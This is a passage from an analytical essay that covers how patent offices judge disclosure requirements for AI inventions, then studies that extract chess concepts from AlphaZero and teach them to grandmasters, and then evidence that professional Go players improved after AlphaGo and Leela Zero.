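Depositing the training data would be less exact. The law firm Sterne Kessler points out that running the same code on the same data twice can produce models that perform differently. A reader could still train a different kind of model on the data or look for gaps, such as a lack of elderly patients in a medical dataset. But the data are harder to publish when they are private or belong to someone else.

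Either deposit would let people reuse the model without understanding it. Anyone with the weights could apply it to new cases without going back to its owner. A farmer with a deposited fertilizer model could get a recommendation for every field and never learn that soil type matters. Without that knowledge, the farmer would have to consult the model again for each new field.

A deposit also covers only what is in it. If an applicant claims every network that performs some task, one set of weights enables only one of those networks, just as the cell line in *Wands* supplied one antibody. But the weights would give researchers something to examine, as a deposited strain gives biologists a genome to sequence. Learning why the model works would take further research, which patent law does not require.

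### How patent offices have judged AI systems

Applicants for AI patents have mostly relied on written descriptions, some of them very short. *Ex parte Lev* (June 2024) concerned a way to detect anomalies in data with a generative adversarial network, which is a pair of networks trained against each other, one to produce imitation data and the other to tell it from real data. The examiner listed 18 things missing from the specification. According to Sterne Kessler, these included the layout of the network, the weights, pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-ordinary language), the loss functions (which measure the errors that training tries to reduce) and an analysis of whether training would settle down at all. The specification had no working example and described the task as "extremely complex".

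The applicants replied that they only had to teach their new way of manipulating the data, and that the patent could treat the networks, a known technology, as a black box. A Google Scholar search for the technology returned more than 10,000 results, which supported their claim that it was known. The Patent Trial and Appeal Board, which hears appeals against examiners' rejections, counted the mature field and the readers' high skill in the applicants' favor but still upheld the rejection.

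The phrase "black box" is misleading here, because it usually means that nobody can explain a network's outputs, and the board did not ask the applicants to explain any. The missing items that Sterne Kessler names all concern how to build and train the system. An applicant could supply all of them and still not know why the network flagged a particular record as an anomaly.

An applicant seems able to leave more to the reader when the machine learning is not the new part of the invention. Two decisions from 2021 illustrate this, although they concern written description, a separate requirement that the specification show the inventor had the invention. In *Ex parte Kirti*, the claims used a model to sort users into groups. The specification gave the training inputs and desired outputs, and the board found this sufficient because any skilled person could pick a standard model and train it.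 In *Ex parte Allen*, the invention scored entries in a patient's records to decide which medications to remove from a list. The specification left the weights to an expert, machine learning or something similar. According to Sterne Kessler, the board did not accept this because the scoring was the invention.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's *In re Starrett* (2023) applies similar reasoning to enablement. Part of the telepathy claim called for a "machine learning task" that recovers images, sounds or feelings that a person has perceived, remembered or imagined. William Starrett, who represented himself, argued that the components were well known. The judges replied that this helps an applicant but is not enough, because the patent itself has to enable what is new. Mondaq's *The Federal Circuit Hints at Enablement Requirements for Artificial Intelligence AI Inventions*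 treats the decision as evidence of how the court thinks about AI. That evidence is limited, because the decision is not binding precedent, machine learning was a minor part of a very strange claim, and the application would probably have failed even without the machine learning part.

Article 83 of the European Patent Convention sets a similar requirement. The decision lawyers cite most often on AI is the EPO Boards of Appeal's *T 0161/18* (2020). The applicant wanted to calculate how much blood a patient's heart pumps from a blood pressure curve measured away from the heart, such as at the wrist. A neural network would convert the curve into the equivalent pressure in the aorta, the main artery leaving the heart. The applicant specified only that the training data should cover patients of different ages, sexes, body types and states of health, and did not identify suitable input data or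 provide even one suitable dataset. The board therefore held that a skilled person could not reproduce the training.

Maucher Jenkins' *The misunderstood classic* notes that the application did suggest a type of network and a standard training method, so the gap was mainly in the data. The board also found the invention obvious, partly because a 2001 conference paper had already used a trained network for the same conversion. This is slightly at odds with the finding that a skilled person could not train such a network in 2005, although a single conference paper is not necessarily common knowledge in the field. The applicant never argued against the disclosure objection.

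Hagel, in *T 0161/18 brings to the fore the requirement of disclosing training data*, wrote that the decision deserved great attention, but the EPO Boards of Appeal's *T 0048/24* (2025) gives it much less weight. That case concerned a patent on estimating the composition of waste in a pit from camera images, so that an incinerator can burn it properly. A competitor cited *T 0161/18* and *T 1669/21*. *T 1669/21* concerned a method for monitoring wear in furnace linings, according to PCK IP's *European Patent Office Boards of Appeal Issues Notable Decision on Machine Learning*. The board declined to take general criteria from either decision. It observed that *T 0161/18* does not explain in detail what information was missing, and it saw no reason to treat machine learning differently from other fields.

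The patent still failed under the ordinary rules. It contained no worked example, and its owner, Ebara, submitted one only in October 2025, with sample images, training statistics and accuracy figures. The board accepted that this example showed one way to make the invention work, but it was not in the patent, and one way was not enough for a claim this broad. The claim covered any type of machine learning and any data from an image, from the raw picture to its average color. Its outputs ranged from three coarse labels for how well the waste burns to a flammability index in steps of 1%. Even ten options each for the learning method, the image data and the output would give 1,000 combinations, and a reader would have to build, train and test a model for each. The board said that neither the breadth nor the work per test was decisive by itself. The patent failed because it gave readers no guidance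 on where to start, a flaw it shared with Amgen's roadmap.

The board added that a patent with clearly defined inputs and outputs might let a skilled reader work out a suitable model without further help. That comment is a good reason not to read *T 0161/18* as requiring every applicant to publish training data. It also suggests caution about Sterne Kessler's advice to treat the 18 items in *Lev* as a kind of checklist, although European decisions do not bind the American board.

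### When AI finds the invention

All these applicants wanted patents on AI systems. A patent on something an AI system found doesn't have to explain why the system chose it, just as it wouldn't have to explain a chemist's hunch. Suppose a model ranks a million compounds by how likely they are to kill a certain bacterium, and the top compound works. The inventors can patent it by giving its structure, a way to synthesize it, a dose and some test results. A chemist can then make and use the drug without the model, its weights or its training data, so the molecule is fully enabled.

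Those grounds may still be worth knowing. If the model ranked the compound highly because of a structural feature that no chemist had connected with killing bacteria, that feature is machine-only knowledge, and it might lead people to other drugs. The public gets one molecule from the patent, but the feature remains undiscovered. Companies could keep adding useful products this way for years without anyone finding out what the models had learned.

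The inventors would have more reason to look for the feature if they wanted to claim every compound that works the same way, since it could serve as the general quality called for under *Amgen*.

### Whether better tools mean shorter patents

A reliable model might let readers pick out the other compounds in such a class without anyone identifying the feature. This is part of a wider dispute about the person skilled in the art, who now also has AI tools. In April 2024 the USPTO asked the public how the spread of these tools affects what this person knows and can do, and therefore what a patent must disclose.

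The argument for shorter patents follows from settled law, which already lets inventors explain less when their readers are more capable. If ordinary software could reliably predict which changes to an antibody preserve its function, conservative substitution would take much less trial and error. Similarly, a reader whose coding tools can build and compare dozens of models in a day needs less instruction than one who has to write each model by hand.

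But a tool released after the filing date cannot save an older patent. *Starrett* requires the patent itself to supply the new part, however capable the reader is. A tool that only runs tests faster may not help much, since *Amgen* and *T 0048/24* were both decided more on the lack of guidance than on the total effort. A tool that predicts which candidates will work is a better substitute for guidance.

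Solve Intelligence's *PTAB Case Studies of AI Disclosure Requirements*, which discusses the more recent decision *Ex parte Husain*, warns that applicants who argue that a skilled reader could fill the gaps in their disclosure can also make their invention look obvious. If any skilled person could fill those gaps with standard tools, an examiner may ask what the inventor contributed.

Shorter patents may teach less to people who want to learn from machines. A reader who asks one model to fill in what a patent on another model leaves out may end up with a working system but no new knowledge, which enablement law permits.

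Lawyers also disagree about whether AI needs separate disclosure rules. Those who think the present rules suffice argue that judges can already demand more from applicants in unpredictable fields, and that the disclosure requirement exists mainly to keep claims in proportion to what inventors disclose. They add that longer specifications would cost more, might discourage filing, and would teach the public little because few engineers read patents. Those who want fuller disclosure reply that a network's behavior comes from its training data as much as from its design, so an applicant can describe the design in full and still keep the data secret.

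The decisions so far mostly support keeping the present rules. Tribunals in the United States and Europe have rejected AI applications that disclosed too little, using the same tests they apply to antibodies and furnaces. But the sample is small and consists largely of applications with obvious gaps. The disclosure rules may also become more important. In September 2025 a USPTO panel overturned a rejection of a Google application for ineligibility, which means that an invention is not the kind of thing a patent can cover. Cooley's *Ex Parte Desjardins* (2025) reports that the office plans to scrutinize such rejections more closely, which would leave disclosure as one of the main remaining limits on AI patents.

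Disclosing more code, weights and training data would not produce explanations either, though it would let a reader rebuild or run the system. Seymore's scheme would grant broader claims to inventors who explain how and why their inventions work, but it relies on inventors being able to find this out, as the ulcer researcher could by identifying a bacterium. The developers of a neural network often have no such explanation to offer and would first have to extract one from the network.

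## AlphaZero's chess concepts taught to four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tried to extract chess concepts from AlphaZero and tested whether people could learn them. They searched the network's activations for vectors that might represent chess knowledge humans lack, turned each vector into a set of puzzles, and gave the puzzles to four grandmasters who hold or have held a world championship title. The grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and in 24 of 51 new puzzles after it. How much this improvement means depends on a long series of steps, starting with how AlphaZero picks a move.

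### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the network as a function that takes a position and returns a policy and a value. The policy gives each possible move a probability. The value estimates how the game will end, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win).

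The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, then explores a branching tree of move sequences from the current position. It favors moves that the policy rates as likely, that have led to positions with high values, and that it has not tried often. The network assigns a value to each new position, and the search uses it to update the average value of each move that led there. After many such simulations, AlphaZero plays a move that the search has visited often.

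The network keeps the search tree small. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the policy controls the breadth of the tree and the value controls its depth. If each side has 30 legal moves at every turn, there are 729 million (30⁶) possible sequences of six moves. If the policy leaves three plausible moves at every turn, only 729 remain. Because of the value, the program doesn't have to play any of them out to checkmate. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program of the time, examined 70 million. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

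AlphaZero learned all this by playing against itself, starting from random weights and the rules of chess. Training adjusted the weights to reduce the quantity

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the result of the game, v is the value the network predicted, π is the share of the search that went to each move, p is the policy, and the last term keeps the weights θ from growing too large. The first term pushes the value toward the real result. The second pushes the policy toward the moves the search preferred, so the network gradually learns to produce at a glance what previously took many simulations. This is the main reason to hope that its activations contain something a person could learn.

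### Human concepts inside the network

Some of what AlphaZero learned is ordinary chess knowledge, and anyone looking for new concepts has to separate them from it. For *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues took positions from 100,000 human games and scored each position on each of a set of concepts. The set included the components of Stockfish's evaluation, such as king safety, and 116 concepts they had programmed themselves, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They then looked for a direction in the activations that predicted each score, in every layer of the network and at many stages of its training.

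Most concepts were hard to read from the activations until about 32,000 training steps. After that, accuracy rose quickly across roughly the first ten of the network's 20 main layers, then levelled off or fell in the later ones. When McGrath and colleagues predicted the network's evaluation of a position from the difference in piece counts alone, the weights for each piece approached the values people usually give them after 128,000 steps. Concepts such as king safety and mobility began to matter later than material (the total worth of a player's pieces).

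The later layers are harder to interpret. For example, Stockfish's score for material became harder to predict from them as training went on. McGrath and colleagues suggest that these layers either select the move or compute features that were not on their list. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a different kind of network, a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50 to 65%. Accuracy also fell by 10 to 20% in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares, so what looked like concepts may have depended partly on familiar arrangements of pieces.

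The deep layers may hold superhuman ideas, but there is a simpler explanation. A layer near the output only has to help choose a move, so it can discard information about the board that no longer affects the choice.

### Searching for concepts without labels

Schut and colleagues had no human labels to work from, so they took their examples from AlphaZero's preferences. Alignment researchers took an interest because the method didn't need such labels. The LessWrong post *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero* connects the study to Collin Burns's argument that such methods should still work on systems that surpass people.

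The search starts with two versions of AlphaZero that are 75 points apart in Elo, the standard chess rating. With that gap, the stronger side can expect about 61% of the points in a match. Schut and colleagues went through AlphaZero's games and kept the positions where the two versions' policies preferred different moves. These positions presumably involve something the network learned late in training, after the simpler concepts.

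For each position they ran the tree search and compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with a line it rejected. If the two lines had nearly the same value and number of visits, they dropped the pair, because the choice between them might have been arbitrary. Otherwise they assumed that some concept was more strongly present along the chosen line. Let zₜ⁺ be the activations at step t of the chosen line and zₜ⁻ those at the same step of the rejected one. The concept vector v is then the solution to this problem:

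minimize ‖v‖₁ = |v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + …

such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t

The sum of absolute values is the L1 norm. Minimizing it tends to set most entries of v to zero, which suits the idea of a concept as a compact unit of knowledge. As written, the condition also allows the all-zero vector, which has the smallest norm but is useless. The example below therefore requires the chosen line to score at least 1 point higher. It uses three activations instead of thousands, and each line is two positions long.

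| Step | Chosen line z⁺ | Rejected line z⁻ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 2, 2) | (2, −1, 0) |
| 2 | (4, 3, 1) | (2, 0, 2) | (2, 3, −1) |

The vector (1, 1, 0) meets the condition, with a lead of 2 − 1 = 1 at step 1 and 2 + 3 = 5 at step 2. Its norm is 2. The vector (½, 0, 0) gives a lead of 1 at both steps with a norm of ½. No vector with a smaller norm works, because no entry in the first difference is larger than 2. The solution uses the first activation and ignores the other two. The second activation has the largest difference at step 2, but its difference at step 1 is negative.

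Sometimes a player chooses a line to avoid something, such as losing a piece. Schut and colleagues cover these cases by reversing the inequality. They also add rejected lines that branch off one move later, two moves later and so on, which rules out more vectors that fit by accident.

Many accidental candidates must remain, though. Comparing a line of ten positions with five rejected lines gives at most 50 inequalities, while v has 16,384 entries in the layer that Schut and colleagues mostly used. Some vector will therefore almost always satisfy the conditions, whether or not the positions share an idea. Schut and colleagues accept that many of their candidates represent familiar concepts or fit only a single position, so the filters that come next matter more than the optimization.

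### Where AlphaZero's games differ from human ones

To decide which layers to search, Schut and colleagues compared the activations that AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games produce in the same network. They measured each set's rank, the number of independent directions in which it varies. With a sample of 17,184 positions, the rank at layer 19 was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for grandmasters' games, a difference of about 5%. At layer 23, which belongs to the policy, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544.

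At the network's input, the human games had a slightly higher rank than AlphaZero's, 730 against 728. The higher rank of AlphaZero's games in this comparison therefore does not seem to come just from more varied positions. So the activations from AlphaZero's games vary in some directions that those from the human sample do not, and layer 19 is a sensible place to look.

This difference in rank does not establish that AlphaZero has 412 superhuman concepts. A direction that appears in one odd position adds as much to the rank as one that matters in thousands, and most directions probably have no teachable meaning. Two samples of human games would also differ somewhat in rank, and the comparison does not measure by how much. The network was trained on AlphaZero's games, so it may simply respond in more detail to the kinds of positions common in them. Human games also don't show everything the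 players know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but avoid it because it is too risky with ten minutes left on the clock.

### Two filters

Schut and colleagues define a concept as something one can pass to another agent to help it solve a task, so they first filter concepts by testing whether they can be taught to another network. They collect a concept's prototypes, positions where v scores AlphaZero's chosen line at least as high as a rejected one at every step, and randomly split them into a teaching set and a test set. The teacher is the final version of AlphaZero, and the student is an earlier version that rarely picks the same move. They train the student on the teaching set to bring its move probabilities closer to the teacher's, then measure how often the two agree on the best move in the test set.

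After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, students performed as well on the selected concepts as AlphaZero had after between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations of self-play. They had not memorized the answers, since the test positions were new to them.

The filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. As Schut and colleagues word it in the published article, however, this figure comes from the rule for choosing the student, which must be the latest version that agrees with the teacher on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. If so, most candidates may have been removed before any teaching began, perhaps because even early versions chose the teacher's moves too often. That would still be a good reason to discard them, but it would not mean that 97.6% of the concepts were unteachable.

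As a control, some students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, with AlphaZero's best moves as the answers. They improved much less than students who trained on a concept's prototypes. But the students who trained on prototypes also did better on random positions, so part of the benefit must have been general. Perhaps the prototypes are just unusually instructive positions.

The students in the published learning curves were also quite weak, since they had trained for only 16,000 iterations. In McGrath and colleagues' study, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik judged that AlphaZero had only a crude grasp of the pieces' worth after 16,000 steps, and that version lost all 100 games to the version at 32,000 steps. The training runs may not be strictly comparable, but a grandmaster could easily already know a lesson that helps such a weak student.

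The second filter is meant to catch old news. It measures how well one can rebuild v by adding up multiples of a fixed number of basic directions, first using directions from human games and then using the same number from AlphaZero's games. The novelty score is

error with human directions − error with AlphaZero's directions

Suppose v is (3, 4), and each source supplies one direction. If the human direction is (1, 0), the closest multiple of it is (3, 0), which is 4 away from v. If AlphaZero's direction is (0, 1), the closest multiple is (0, 4), which is 3 away. The score is positive, meaning v is better described using AlphaZero's games. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of directions they tried.

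This removed another 27.1%. Together, the two filters kept about 17 of every 1,000 candidates. The novelty filter is the weaker one, partly because the candidates came from AlphaZero's games, which gives AlphaZero's directions an advantage. Schut and colleagues also note that novelty in chess is partly a matter of opinion. Every strong player knows about sacrifices, weak pawns and slow regroupings of pieces, but a plan that combines them may still be new.

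### The lesson

The human study had three phases. Each grandmaster's puzzles covered a different set of three or four concepts. In the first phase, they solved four puzzles for each concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles, counting repeats. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

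The grandmasters received examples but no description of what the examples had in common, so they had to find the shared idea themselves. Chess coaches often teach this way, with sets of puzzles on a theme, although a coach would normally name the theme. Schut and colleagues chose this method to avoid the mistakes that a written explanation might introduce. They also had no written explanation to give.

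The preprint reported the scores as percentages, and the published article gives the counts:

| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The preprint gives the fourth grandmaster's score after the lesson as 44%, which would be 7 of 16 puzzles. The article's stated gain of 6 points fits a total of 16 better than the article's own count of 15, but the difference of one puzzle doesn't affect anything important.

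All four grandmasters improved, by 22 percentage points overall. Treating each puzzle as an independent trial, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about 4 to 40 points, and chance alone would produce a difference this large roughly one time in 50. The first grandmaster accounts for much of this result. The other three went from 13 of 40 puzzles to 19 of 39, a difference that chance alone would produce about one time in seven.

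Schut and colleagues also analyzed the results by concept. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small. Even the least spread-out changes that fit these counts and add up to the total gain of 11 puzzles (five gains of two puzzles, three gains of one and two losses of one) give a standard error of about 0.3, so the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. The gain is probably still not due to chance, but the evidence is much weaker than it would be if the published standard error were right.

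### A queen sacrifice and a missed pawn move

One concept that a grandmaster seems to have learned involves moves that improve the placement of White's pieces and prepare an unusual sacrifice several moves later. In one puzzle from before the lesson, the grandmaster chose 9.Be3 (bishop to e3 on White's ninth move), which brings out a piece and helps control the center, as textbooks recommend. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5 instead. Black pushes a pawn to h6 to chase the bishop away, and the bishop retreats to e3 after all.

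White appears to have wasted a move, but so has Black, and the only change is that Black's pawn now stands on h6. AlphaZero's line continues

11.Nxd4 exd4 12.Qxd4 Ng4 13.hxg4 Bxd4 14.Bxd4

and White has given up the queen, worth 9 points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop worth 6. Players do sacrifice queens, usually for an immediate attack. Here White simply carries on developing. The sacrifice works because the pawn on h6 has left Black's king exposed. According to Schut and colleagues, White stands better with the pawn on h6 and would be lost without it.

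In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero moves its queen to d2 and in one continuation later pushes a pawn to b4, directly in front of its own king. The grandmaster missed this as well. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster called the plan "not natural" and gave their own explanation of why the queen move works, saying that it stops a Black knight from reaching e4, protects the f4 square and prepares the pawn push.

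The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from none of four puzzles to two of four. The examples are striking, but the improvement could easily be luck. If the lesson made no difference and the player could solve only two of the eight puzzles, there would be about a one in five chance that both were in the second test.

The concept is also hard to describe. Schut and colleagues concede that what the two positions have in common is not immediately clear. They drew a graph of how the vector relates to concepts with human names, and found links to space (the territory behind a player's pawns) and to recapturing material. These links fit the examples, but "gain space and win material back later" describes so many chess plans that a player could not use it to find 9.Bg5.

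The preprint by Schut and colleagues also describes a concept that did not transfer from one position to another. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's 33.g4 in the first but missed 18.a4 in the second. Both moves push a pawn within two files of the board's edge, on opposite sides. The grandmaster may have found 33.g4 by ordinary reasoning, without learning the concept. Or the concept may have been clear but the second position harder, or the vector may have grouped two positions that need different ideas. Scoring answers only as right or wrong cannot separate these explanations. Distinguishing them would have required many more puzzles per concept, and grandmasters of this rank have little time.

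### Other reasons the scores might have risen

The study had no comparison group, so the grandmasters may have improved for reasons unrelated to the concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that after seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player may start looking for complicated and counterintuitive moves in general. They argue that players at this level search for hidden ideas anyway and are harder to influence in this way. That is plausible, but the first grandmaster missed all 12 puzzles and may have learned from the solutions that the natural move is usually wrong, which would be a useful hint for the test.

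The study of grandmasters lacked the control used for the networks. A second group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's lines from random positions before taking the same final test. Another design would need no extra players. Each grandmaster already worked on three or four concepts, so Schut and colleagues could have taught each player half of those concepts and tested all of them. If scores rose only on the taught concepts, a general hint would be a poor explanation for the improvement. Either design would need more puzzles, because detecting a difference between 25% and 47% four times out of five takes about 70 puzzles in each group.

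The puzzles before and after the lesson were different, as they must be in a transfer test. Schut and colleagues assigned them at random, so neither test was harder by design. But each test had only four puzzles per concept, so one or two easy ones can create an apparent gain or hide a real one. Schut and colleagues add that overthinking and differences in how teachable the concepts are may have affected the scores.

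A grandmaster scored a point by agreeing with AlphaZero, but according to the preprint, a right move with the wrong reasoning counted as incorrect. This rule guards against lucky guesses, although someone has to judge the reasoning. It doesn't address a more basic problem, which is that AlphaZero's choice may not be the only good one. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and looked at a position in the Ruy Lopez opening where many experts consider two replies equally good. In two runs, the network's policy gave one reply a probability of about 90% and the other less than 5%. In the other two runs, the preference was reversed. A student who learned to agree with any one of these networks would therefore have picked up some of its arbitrary preferences along with its knowledge of chess.

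The puzzles are probably less affected than that opening, because Schut and colleagues used the full search and dropped pairs of lines with similar values. For the queen sacrifice, they also give a reason why the natural move is worse. Stockfish, now considerably stronger than when it lost to AlphaZero, could still provide a simple independent check by measuring how much worse each grandmaster's move is than AlphaZero's. Scoring the answers this way would credit a player who found a different move of equal quality.

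Kim and colleagues suggest testing more directly whether someone has learned a machine's concept, by asking them to predict whether it is present in new positions. For AlphaZero, a grandmaster could look at two lines and say which one scores higher on the concept vector. Agreement with the vector would be evidence that the grandmaster had learned the concept, whereas a player can find a good move without it.

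The study also measured puzzle-solving soon after a lesson, and the grandmasters had limited time to study. The LessWrong post goes further than these results in its summary, which says that grandmasters can improve their own play by watching AlphaZero. Nobody checked whether the four won more games or could still find the moves a month later.

Schut and colleagues made more cautious claims in the published version than in the preprint. They wrote "we show that this is possible" in the preprint's abstract, referring to extracting and learning such knowledge. In the published abstract, they call the work a "preliminary human study" and a proof of concept, and they say in the article that statistical conclusions would need a larger study. Proof of concept seems a fair description. The study gives some reason to believe that the best players can pick up ideas from a program's internal representations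 by studying examples, but rather less reason to believe that they learned the 13 specific concepts.

### Concepts from other chess programs

Other researchers cannot rerun the whole study, because AlphaZero's code and games belong to DeepMind. But Schut and colleagues published all the puzzles they used with the grandmasters, so anyone with access to strong players could repeat the lesson with a comparison group. No one seems to have done so as of late 2026.

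The search for concepts is easier to repeat on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the comparison of chosen and rejected lines to this program, and its code is public. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a list of activations x as a sum of a few features from a large collection:

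x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + b

Each d is a direction, each f measures how strongly it is present (most are zero), and b is a constant. Schut and colleagues solve a new problem for each candidate, while an autoencoder learns all the directions at once from many positions. The contrastive version favors features that differ between the two lines. A feature that recurs across many positions is less likely to fit just one of them by accident, but it is not necessarily new or teachable. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) trained autoencoders on networks that play chess and Othello, at a layer where simpler methods could already read many board properties.

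These methods still produce directions that somebody has to interpret. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) start from language instead. They score a written explanation of a chess move by how well the motif it describes carries over to new positions, which amounts to a transfer test without a human learner. Leading language models scored surprisingly poorly, often because they described surface features of the board. Press and Golubev then had the same models look for properties that appear in one continuation but not the other. This method, BinProp, nearly tripled the average score and also found useful concepts in Go, draughts and shogi without further adjustment.

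Like Schut and colleagues, they learn from the contrast between a better line and a worse one, but they produce a sentence that a club player can read. Their result therefore comes closer to the general quality that the Supreme Court wanted in *Amgen*. However, the language model may describe positions only in words people already have, so the method could miss ideas that have no name. Their score also measures the explanation, not whether a person who read it would play better.

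Which lessons are useful also depends on the player. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) studies when a program should step in to help someone during a game. In a preliminary analysis, a weak enemy king was strongly associated with interventions for low-skilled players but not for highly skilled ones, possibly because strong players already know how to finish an attack. Schut and colleagues, who taught only world champions, suggest that other players might need something other than puzzles to learn AlphaZero's concepts.

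## What professional Go players learned after AlphaGo

The chess study tested four grandmasters after a single lesson. In Go, hundreds of professionals have studied for years with programs that can beat them, and databases hold the moves of their official games. Several research teams have used these records to find out whether the players improved, when, and in which part of the game.

### What players could see

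Before 2016, professionals learned by going over one another's games, often in groups. AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol in March 2016 gave them games by a stronger player. In May 2017 DeepMind released 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself, and then retired the program. A game record shows where each stone went, but not which moves AlphaGo rejected or how it expected play to continue. Players could argue about the reasons for move 37 and many other moves, but they could not check their guesses.

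Leela Zero, an open-source program that used AlphaGo's published methods, came out on October 25, 2017. Tools such as Lizzie show its analysis on a board, with colored circles marking promising moves and the estimated probability of winning for each. Players can see the continuation it predicts after any of these moves, or try a move of their own to see the program's reply and how much their estimated chance of winning would fall.

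If AlphaGo ignores a threatened group of stones and plays elsewhere, a player can't tell from the game record alone whether the group was safe or expendable. With Leela Zero, the player can play the attacking move and see how the program responds. The group was safe if the program's reply saves it, and expendable if it dies and the win probability barely changes.

Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, describe Leela Zero as displaying its "reasoning processes". Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, write that "AI does not explain", referring to the same kind of program. Both descriptions are partly true. Players can see the consequences of a move in great detail but are given no principle, so they have to work out for themselves what applies to the next game. Dharna and colleagues point out that newer models can justify their actions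 in English, which the Go programs in these studies did not do.

### The Human-AI Gap

To measure improvement, Shin, Kim and Kim defined a quantity they call the Human-AI Gap. For every move a professional played, they had Leela Zero choose its own move in the same position. They then had it estimate the player's chance of winning after each of the two moves:

gap = V(position after the program's move) − V(position after the player's move)

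V is the program's estimate of a player's chance of winning, in percent. If Black would have a 56% chance after Leela Zero's move and has a 52.5% chance after the move Black actually played, the gap is 3.5 percentage points. The gap would have been zero if Black had played Leela Zero's move.

Shin and colleagues calculated this gap for 1,357,523 moves by 357 Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. The mean was 3.52 points but the median was only 1.68, so many moves had small gaps and a minority of bad ones raised the mean.

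The gap barely changed in the 19 months after AlphaGo beat Lee. It fell clearly after Leela Zero's release, but almost entirely in each player's first 50 moves, or roughly the first 100 moves of a game. The curves from before AlphaGo and after Leela Zero overlap from a player's 51st move to the 140th. Shin, Kim and Kim suggest that mid-game positions may be too complex, and vary too much between games, for players to extract new principles from them.

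### A comparison with players in military service

Other things changed in Go during these years, so a falling gap alone doesn't show that the programs caused it. Shin, Kim and Kim therefore looked for professionals who had little access to the programs. South Korean men must serve 18 to 24 months in the military before they turn 29. Players in service mostly stay on base, without a powerful computer, and can enter at most about one tournament a month. The gap stayed roughly flat throughout for players who had been away from the programs for at least six months, but fell for the others after Leela Zero came out.

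*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), an earlier version of the work, reports that between AlphaGo's match and Leela Zero's release, the gap of players with access fell by 0.076 points more than that of the soldiers (standard error 0.133). After the release, the difference was 0.278 points (standard error 0.094). Only the later figure is statistically significant, and Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that players learned from the program's reasoning and not from its moves alone.

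The numbers don't quite support this contrast. The 95% interval for the AlphaGo period runs from a fall of about 0.34 points to a rise of about 0.19, so it includes the 0.278-point fall found later. Players may have learned as much from AlphaGo's moves as from Leela Zero's analysis, and this comparison could have missed it. Soldiers were also a poor control group for the AlphaGo period, because a game record fits on a page and they could have read one while on leave.

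The group is also small, and a soldier who plays one game in a month contributes 50 moves to that month's average. Besides losing access to the software, soldiers miss ordinary practice and the company of other professionals. To check whether service itself does harm, Shin and colleagues ran the same comparison on players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo's match. They found no significant effect, but the estimate of 0.081 points has a standard error of 0.090, so an effect of a quarter of a point in one direction remains possible, which is nearly as large as the benefit they attribute to the programs.

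### Larger samples

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) covers a much longer period, from 1950 to 2021, and more than 5.8 million moves. It includes only the first 60 moves of each game. This time KataGo scored the moves, after simulating 10,000 continuations for each one. Average move quality hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply by about 0.6 percentage points a move after 2016 and 2017.

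The resulting graph plots the average across all players, and the band around the line is the uncertainty in that average. So it doesn't show that the weakest professionals had overtaken the strongest players of the years before AlphaGo. The essayist Karlsson first read it that way, then added a correction.

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the first 30 moves of 24,973 major games from 2015 through 2019, or 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals from several countries. Before the programs became available, the average move lowered the player's winning probability by 2.47 percentage points compared with Leela Zero's choice. Afterward the average loss was 0.756 points smaller, a drop of about 30%. Each player makes 15 of those 30 moves, so the typical professional's total loss in the opening fell from about 37 points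 to about 26, with the opponent losing about as much.

Players also made about a third fewer serious errors, meaning moves that lowered their winning probability by at least 10 percentage points. Crazy Stone, an older program far weaker than professionals, produced no visible improvement when it came out in 2015. This suggests that the strength of the new programs mattered and that more practice against a computer was not enough.

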